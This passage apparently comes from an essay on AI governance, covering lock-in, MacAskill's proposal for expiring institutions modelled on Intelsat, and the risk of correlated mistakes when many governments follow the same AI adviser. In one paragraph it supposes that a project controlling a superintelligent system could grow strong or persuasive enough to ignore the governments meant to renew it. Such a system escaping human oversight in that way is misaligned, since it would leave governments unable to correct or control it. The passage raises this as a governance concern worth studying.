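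The post on Overcoming Bias replies that no power on Earth could last forever, because it would face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. Even if that is right, a billion years is long enough for a mistake to matter.

Lock-in affects problem solvers as well as people who pursue ideals. A small step that improves life immediately may also rule out all the alternatives, for example if a country accepts permanent surveillance in return for an end to crime. Both groups would therefore need to consider how hard each step is to reverse. The landscape models don't measure this because they treat every step as equally easy to undo.

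In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill suggests that major new institutions should be explicitly temporary. For instance, the rules for a national or international project to build superintelligence would lapse unless governments renewed them. As a partial model, he and Rose Hadshar point to Intelsat, the US-led international project that built the first global communications satellite network.

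An expiry date forces people to reconsider an institution they might otherwise leave in place, but someone has to be able to enforce it. A satellite operator cannot defy the governments that created it. A project that controlled a superintelligent system might become strong enough to ignore them, or persuasive enough to win every vote. Governments would probably have to divide control of such a project from the beginning.

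### The same advice for everyone

Many searches are better than one only if they differ. In an earlier example, ten societies each had an independent 35% chance of finding the ideal, so the chance that at least one would find it was about 99%. If all ten followed the same AI's advice and so succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 35%. If they were equally likely to all follow the same advice or all search independently, the chance would be about 67%.

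This could happen even if every government could still choose its own adviser. Nearly all the language models in the oil game started on the same square because they were copies of one system. If a hundred governments ask the same system how to reform pensions, many may adopt versions of one plan, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

Leibo and colleagues want communities to adapt AI systems to their own norms, partly because a system that has to suit everyone becomes bland. They accept that many of these systems could be versions of one general model. The versions might then differ in manners and values but share mistakes about how economies or people work. A socialist cooperative and a religious town could receive very different advice based on the same false prediction.

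A shared adviser could still be worth having if it was good enough. Suppose that with its advice, there was a 90% chance that all ten societies reached the ideal and a 10% chance that none did. On average, nine would reach it, compared with three or four if they searched independently and didn't copy one another. But if they searched independently, the chance that none reached it would be only about 1%. Independent searches look much better if societies can easily copy a success, or if their failures are permanent.

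Governments could try to use good advice from AI systems while keeping some of their independence. They could consult systems from several developers, write down their own proposals before asking for any, and let some regions ignore the advice. Regulators would also have to test whether the systems make different mistakes on questions with known answers, because systems from different developers may make the same mistakes if they are trained on similar text.
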